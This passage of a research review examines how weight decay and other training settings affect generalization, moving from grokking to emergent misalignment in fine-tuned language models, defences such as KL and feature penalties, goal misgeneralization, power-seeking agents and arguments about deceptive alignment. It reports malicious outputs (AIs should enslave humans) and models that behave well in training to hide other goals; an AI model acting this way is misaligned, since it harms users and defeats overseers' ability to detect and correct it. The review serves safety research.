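Wang and colleagues explain this by counting the facts that each circuit has to store. In the run described above, about 38,000 basic facts had conclusions in the training data, and there were 7.2 times as many conclusions as facts. A memorizing circuit has to store both the facts and the conclusions, about 312,000 items. The general circuit looks up one fact in its lower layers and the next in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of the basic facts, or 76,000 items. Adding more conclusions per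 basic fact made generalization faster, and at 18 per fact the network reached 96.7% generalization accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference, so the composition of the data matters more here than its amount.

The network could not combine basic facts that had never appeared in a training conclusion, even after 2 million steps, or 20 weight-decay times. Training did not reward it for storing a second copy of these facts in the upper layers, and weight decay would only penalize such a copy. On a different task, comparing two entities, the network did generalize to such facts.

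The main evidence on pretraining with real text comes from Li, Fan and Zhou's *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). They examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, in mathematics, code and two kinds of question answering. They grouped training texts by when the loss on them became low and stable, and test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, then matched the groups by similarity. In each pair they show, test accuracy rose well after the training loss had levelled off. The delay varied between groups and was longer for harder material. They call this pattern local grokking.

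This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test groups contain questions that the model began to answer reliably at a given time, so the method itself partly produces a sharp rise around that time. A low loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has memorized a text, since Li and colleagues note that the loss on a text can level off before the model has seen it. The model's internal routing provides better evidence. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and its routes for different texts continued to become more alike after the loss had levelled off. This resembles the hidden progress in grokking experiments. But Li and colleagues studied a single pretraining run, so their results cannot show whether weight decay caused the change or affected its timing.

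### Much stronger decay for repeated data

When text is scarce and models see it many times, pretraining becomes more like a grokking task. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens and tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and λ together:

| Parameters | η | Epochs | Best λ | Weight-decay times in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
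| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 29 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 10 |

The last column accounts for the falling learning rate. For comparison, the best run with 300 million parameters at the usual λ of 0.1 lasted only about 0.3 weight-decay times. Larger models eventually did worse on new text when λ was fixed at 0.1, but kept improving when it was tuned. Later results are consistent with this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) needed a λ of up to 1.6 for a 30-million-parameter model when training repeated the data often, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that the best λ increased with depth.

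Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, separated the cost of strong decay from its benefit. Their simplest formula adds an overfitting term to the usual prediction of the loss:

P · R · N/U

R is the number of extra epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the coefficient P by about 70% but raised the loss when training for a single epoch. The best λ therefore depends on how often the data repeat. With 250 million different tokens and a large compute budget, the best predicted setup with λ = 1 reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.3, compared with 23.1 at λ = 0.1.

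These results show that λ affects how well a model generalizes after a run of practical length, but not whether weaker decay would eventually lead to a different solution. At λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the 300-million-parameter model would need about 770 epochs to undergo as much decay as in its best run, and Kim and colleagues' search stopped at 64. Theory still gives a reason to expect a lasting difference, because real text contains arbitrary details that no general rule predicts. As with wrong labels, weak decay could favour memorizing these details however long training lasts.

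### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is usually far too short for weight decay to have much effect. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists a two-epoch instruction-tuning run of 3.4 billion tokens, with batches of 1 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.000025. That is about 3,400 steps, or 6,800 if the token total covers only one epoch. At λ = 0.1, the weight-decay time would be 400,000 steps, so decay would shrink a parameter by less than 2% over the run.

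Many developers use even less decay, or none. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) both set λ to zero for supervised fine-tuning, though the second used 0.01 for the later reinforcement learning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* used a λ of 0.0000001, which at its highest learning rate gives a weight-decay time of 100 billion steps. If fine-tuning with so little decay changes a model's algorithm, weight decay is almost certainly not the reason.

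To fit one weight-decay time into 3,400 steps at the Olmo Hybrid learning rate, λ would have to be about 12. Decay that strong would also shrink the weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining.

Low-rank adapters avoid this problem. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction, the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + UV

Decay on U and V shrinks the correction and leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged, so it pulls the model back toward W₀ instead of toward zero. After harmful fine-tuning, it would pull the model toward its earlier behaviour, whether good or bad. The correction is the product of U and V, so it shrinks twice as fast as either factor. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, decay alone would shrink the correction by about 7% in 3,400 steps. With a λ of about 1.5, it would shrink the correction by a factor of 2.7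 in the same number of steps.

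## Tests on safe and unsafe generalization in language models

Weight decay favours whichever algorithm needs the smaller parameter norm, which may not be the safe one. Experiments on fine-tuned language models give some evidence about which kind of solution needs the smaller norm and how much training settings affect the result.

### When a smaller norm is safer

Take again the model that can learn either honesty or approval-seeking. Suppose its graders make a few mistakes, so honesty leaves a loss of 0.05 and approval-seeking a loss of 0.03. One algorithm has a complexity of 200 and the other 300. All these numbers are invented. Adding λ times the complexity to the loss gives these totals:

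| λ | Honesty (200) | Approval-seeking (300) | Honesty (300) | Approval-seeking (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

If honesty is the simpler algorithm, as in the first two columns of totals, it has the lower total once λ exceeds the crossing strength of 0.0002. If approval-seeking is simpler, honesty never has the lower total, and stronger decay widens the gap.

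It is hard to guess which case is realistic. A pretrained language model can already predict what people will say, so fine-tuning may only have to connect its answers to existing circuits to produce approval-seeking. That could be a small change even though approval-seeking might seem more complex, since the model has to track what its graders believe as well as what is true. The size of the change is then what matters, especially if weight decay acts on a low-rank adapter and not on the original weights.

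### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. After fine-tuning, the models sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One answer to a question about humans and AI was that AIs should enslave humans.

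The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the first report gave a rate of 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code.

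Insecure code alone does not explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The affected models also differ from jailbroken ones, which comply with harmful requests. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that models trained on insecure code still refused most such requests.

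The training data fit at least two generalizations. A model could write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before, or it could become malicious in general. Evans, a co-author of the first report, suggests that every training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant would be more likely to write such code. Only the coding behaviour has to change, but no training example penalizes malice elsewhere. The broad change is incomplete, because the models gave more misaligned answers when a question looked like a coding prompt.

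*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes a finding by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that a model needs a smaller change in its parameters to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned in one narrow area. The general solution was also more stable. Weight decay on an adapter penalizes the size of the parameter change, so if the finding holds widely, stronger decay would favour broad misalignment over the narrow kind. This is a prediction, since the finding does not cover the effect of varying the decay strength λ.

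How easily training causes misalignment varies a great deal between models and datasets. Of 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues found that a model with only 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code, but 20% after bad medical advice, 25% after bad legal advice and 26% after bad security advice.

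The form of the training data also affects whether fine-tuning causes misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for texts related to the internal features that drive misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did.

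### Stopping earlier

Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models at regular intervals during 40 steps of training on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8, after about 1,000 examples, and showed no detectable misalignment, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last checkpoint that passed their test had learned 93% of the task on average and 75% in the worst case.

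They conclude that misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. However, their test detects misalignment somewhat late, because a checkpoint passed if it did not differ significantly from a model trained on secure code. A small increase could therefore go unnoticed. In the runs that Evans described, misalignment rose gradually, and the gap between these models and those trained on secure code was visible very early. Both observations fit a steady rise that takes time to become distinguishable from noise.

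Early stopping was much less effective when the task was close to the unwanted behaviour. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models did worse on the general alignment test. On average, their scores began to fall after they had made 39% of their progress on the task, and no model could learn 90% of the task without this decline. Most of the models that also became untruthful did so later, so stopping early could usually prevent the untruthfulness.

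OpenAI does not provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A much lower learning rate with the same number of steps also moves the parameters less, so it may amount to stopping early. With either method, a model that passes its tests could still become misaligned if someone continued training it.

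*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) studied how fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples can make a model more willing to produce harmful content. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005. With 100 training examples, it peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. This peak may reflect two opposing effects, because larger batches reduce gradient noise and also mean fewer updates when the number of passes through the data is fixed. Gradient noise alone should have changed harmfulness in only one direction as batches grew.

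### A search over learning-rate schedules

The most direct search for a better generalization varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during a run. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps. Some schedules lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it repeatedly. A workshop abstract for the paper gives the number of schedules as 29.

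Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether any schedule led to a solution that fitted the financial data as well as the others but was less misaligned elsewhere. They looked for pairs of runs in which run A had a lower training loss than run B and also a better alignment score, and recorded the largest difference in score. On a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Questions | Number | Largest difference | Correlation between loss and alignment |
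|---|---|---|---|
| From the first report | 24 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The largest difference between any two runs shrank as Zhang and colleagues added questions, which suggests that most of it was measurement noise. The 29 runs form 406 pairs, so the largest difference would be above zero even if all the schedules were equally good. Alignment mainly followed the training loss, and runs that fitted the harmful advice better were more misaligned in general. The researchers saw a similar pattern in most of the other models and datasets they tried.

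None of the schedules tested gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. This is good evidence that the schedule has no large effect in that setting, but the tests covered only one model, one dataset and adapter training. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were equally misaligned.

Zhang and colleagues did not sweep weight decay or batch size. We would probably have learned little from a sweep over ordinary values of λ, because fine-tuning is so short. At the higher of their two learning rates, 0.00003, and λ = 0.1, the weight-decay time is about 333,000 steps, or 1,100 times the length of a run. Batch size is a more practical setting to test, since it affects gradient noise, which acts from the first step.

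### Switching back and forth

If emergent misalignment were a lasting change of algorithm, a model's history should affect how it responds to later training. Rao, Gong and colleagues tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They also ran a second series that began with good advice.

A difference in answer length, not the order of training, made the results look like strong path dependence. Bad advice made the model misaligned, about 40 good examples restored it, and it then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

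Rao and colleagues conclude that the effect is brittle. But they reproduced emergent misalignment itself, so their result mainly weakens claims about how quickly and permanently models recover. Earlier, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred benign examples restored alignment. That experiment needs the same check on response length before its result can be compared with Rao and colleagues' result.

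An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction in which the adapter's parameters were moving. Rao and colleagues also failed to confirm this link. They saw such a turn at around step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment did not rise at that point, and later phases showed many smaller turns whether the model was getting better or worse.

### Penalizing a change in behaviour

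A developer who trusts the original model can penalize departures from its behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each word the model might produce next, it compares the probability under the new model with that under the old one:

KL = Σ p_new · log(p_new / p_old)

Training then minimizes L + β·KL, where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. The penalty is zero if these shares stay the same, 0.51β if the harmful share rises to 50%, and 1.76β if it rises to 90%.

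This is quite different from penalizing the norm. Consider a model with two parameters that multiplies its input x by both:

| Parameters | Squared norm | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | 2 | x |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | x |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −x |

The second setting more than doubles the squared norm without changing the model's behaviour, while the third reverses the output and leaves the norm the same. Weight decay would penalize only the second setting more than the original, and a behavioural penalty would penalize only the third. A behavioural penalty can therefore preserve safe behaviour even if that behaviour needs a larger norm. But it equally preserves the original model's faults, and it applies directly only to the prompts used to compute it during training.

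Kaczér and colleagues tested this penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same prompts as in the fine-tuning data. For bad medical advice, the results were:

| β | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% |

The right-hand column shows how well the model learned its intended task, which here was to give bad advice. At β = 0.03, the penalty halved general misalignment without weakening the intended behaviour. Removing more than 90% of the misalignment required a β of 0.1, which also made the model give bad medical advice about a third less often. Across all four domains, β = 0.1 reduced general misalignment by 90% to 92% and the intended behaviour by 31% to 62%. Most of these figures come from single runs.

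The KL penalty impaired learning on some harmless tasks but not others. Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that + meant multiplication and × meant addition. Ordinary fine-tuning reached about 30% accuracy on this task, while the model trained with the penalty stayed at zero. On questions in Faroese, which the model could not answer at first, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. The arithmetic task may be harder under the penalty because it requires the model to contradict something it already does confidently.

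Weight decay cannot have affected these results much, because at λ = 0.01 it shrank the adapter's parameters by less than 0.04% over a run of about 340 steps.

The effect of the penalty may not last once developers remove it. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty. The penalty changes which solution has the lowest total loss, and without it the broad solution is again the more efficient way to fit the data.

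Kaczér and colleagues also tried to separate the two generalizations by changing the training data. They added 5% of harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much worse than an aligned model did. In the medical case, general misalignment fell to 1.5%, about as low as with the KL penalty, but the model still gave bad medical advice 52% of the time. Incoherent answers were more common, at 10.6% compared with 0.5%, although ordinary fine-tuning produced about as many. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the same share of added data reduced misalignment only from 35% to 8%.

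### Penalizing selected features

A penalty can also target particular parts of a model's internal activity. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into tens of thousands of features. They selected 20 features that they could adjust directly to make a normal version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misaligned, or a misaligned version normal. During fine-tuning, they penalized each of these features only when it moved beyond its original level in the harmful direction.

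After one epoch of training on bad financial advice without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21%. A strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. Averaged over six domains, a strength of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the intended task by 4%. At similar levels of task performance, this penalty prevented more misalignment than the KL penalty.

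These results come from a single epoch. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training with the same penalty, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. They traced it to unpenalized features in the same or earlier layers that could have the same effect. Penalizing these as well kept misalignment lower. Over longer training, the original penalty thus seemed mainly to delay misalignment.

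*AsFT* (2025) applies a similar idea to the parameters by penalizing updates in directions associated with harm. Penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 reduced harmful outputs while preserving performance, whereas restricting updates along a different direction left harmfulness high at every strength. The direction of an update can therefore affect safety more than its size does.

### Agents that learn a proxy goal

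In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. It may learn a *proxy goal*, one that earned rewards in training but differs from what the developers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gives the standard example. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

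"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which goal the agent learned. Going to the end probably needs a smaller circuit because the agent does not have to recognize the coin, so weight decay might favour the wrong goal. Changing the training data did change the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. This experiment does not show whether changing λ, changing the gradient noise or training for longer would change the goal while the coin stays at the end.

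Some evidence on training length comes from a different kind of game. Kaczér and colleagues cite 2023 work by Pan, Chan and colleagues on agents trained purely for reward in text-based stories. These agents began to seek power and break moral rules early in training, and did so more as training continued. The reward itself encouraged this behaviour, so longer training strengthened a goal the agents were already learning, rather than determining which of two equally rewarded goals they learned.

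Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment also occurs when reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. A KL penalty can be used there too, but it can prevent useful learning. In a small test by Kaczér and colleagues, reinforcement learning without the penalty raised accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the penalty's weight β set to 0.1, 0.3 and 1, final accuracy was 88%, 78% and 61%. They did not test whether the penalty changed which goal a model learned.

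### Simplicity and deceptive goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues warned of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model has a goal its developers did not intend but acts as they want during training so that training does not change the goal. Such a model's training loss can be as low as an honest model's, so something other than the loss has to determine which of the two training produces.

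Hubinger argued in *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?* (2022) that simplicity may favour the deceptive model. To have the intended goal, a model must store a detailed description of what people value, or at least a reliable way of finding out. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and can work out that behaving well in training serves that goal. There are also many more such goals than intended ones.

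Carlsmith examined these arguments in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and put the chance of such behaviour at about 25% for sufficiently advanced, goal-directed models trained with ordinary methods, but gave the argument from simplicity only modest weight. If a model has already learned about human values to predict text, its goal can simply refer to that knowledge. For example, picking out one of a million stored concepts takes about 20 bits of information, only 10 more than picking out one of a thousand, which is a tiny difference in a network with billions of parameters. A deceptive model also needs extra reasoning to decide when to behave well, which is itself a disadvantage.

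Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They argue that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize, because the vast majority of functions that fit the training data fail on other data. Networks learn modular addition, for example, even though almost every table that fits the training pairs is wrong on the other pairs. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal, stored separately from the rest of its behaviour, that training could set to any one of many options.

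Hubinger and other defenders of the argument replied that it should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more of these than complex ones do, which would explain why networks generalize. This reply meets the objection, but the argument then needs empirical evidence that deceptive solutions occupy more of parameter space than honest ones, or that training favours them for another reason. Counting possible goals does not establish either.

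In Hubinger's argument, simplicity means a short description, whereas weight decay favours a small norm and gradient noise tends to favour a large volume. These properties don't always go together even in small networks. The Fourier solution to modular addition, for example, has a low norm but seems to occupy a small volume. So even if a deceptive goal had the shorter description, we could not conclude that raising λ would make deception more likely or that lowering it would make it less likely.

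### From grokking to large models

The training loss suggests that emergent misalignment and grokking have different mechanisms, although Betley and colleagues compared the two and Schreiber and Goldstein observed a late onset like grokking's. In grokking, a network changes its algorithm while its training loss hardly moves, so a weak force such as weight decay can determine the direction of the change. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment grew as the training loss fell, and the pressure to fit the harmful examples is enough to explain this without regularization.

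Another difference is that a network in a grokking experiment starts with random parameters and has to build its general circuit over thousands of steps. A language model already has circuits for helpful and malicious behaviour from pretraining, and a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can shift the balance between them. How easily fine-tuning can strengthen each circuit may therefore matter more than how much norm the circuit would need if the network had to build it from scratch.

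The analogy to pretraining itself is limited because models see most text only a few times and their loss never reaches zero. Some researchers still draw a more general conclusion from grokking, that solutions which generalize well often need many parts of a network to work together, and that regularization favours these solutions once there is enough data. This conclusion concerns generalization to new inputs of the same kind. A deceptive model would also generalize well in this sense, because it would give good answers to new test questions for as long as it expected to benefit from doing so.

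Deception is much harder to study than grokking because a deceptive model and an honest one could give the same answers on every behavioural test, however long training lasted. In modular addition, researchers can tell which algorithm a network uses by testing it on held-out pairs, then check the answer by examining its circuits. To find out whether λ, noise or training length affects whether a model becomes deceptive or honest, researchers would need a way to distinguish the two by their internals, or training data that deliberately produce both kinds of model with a known difference in behaviour.
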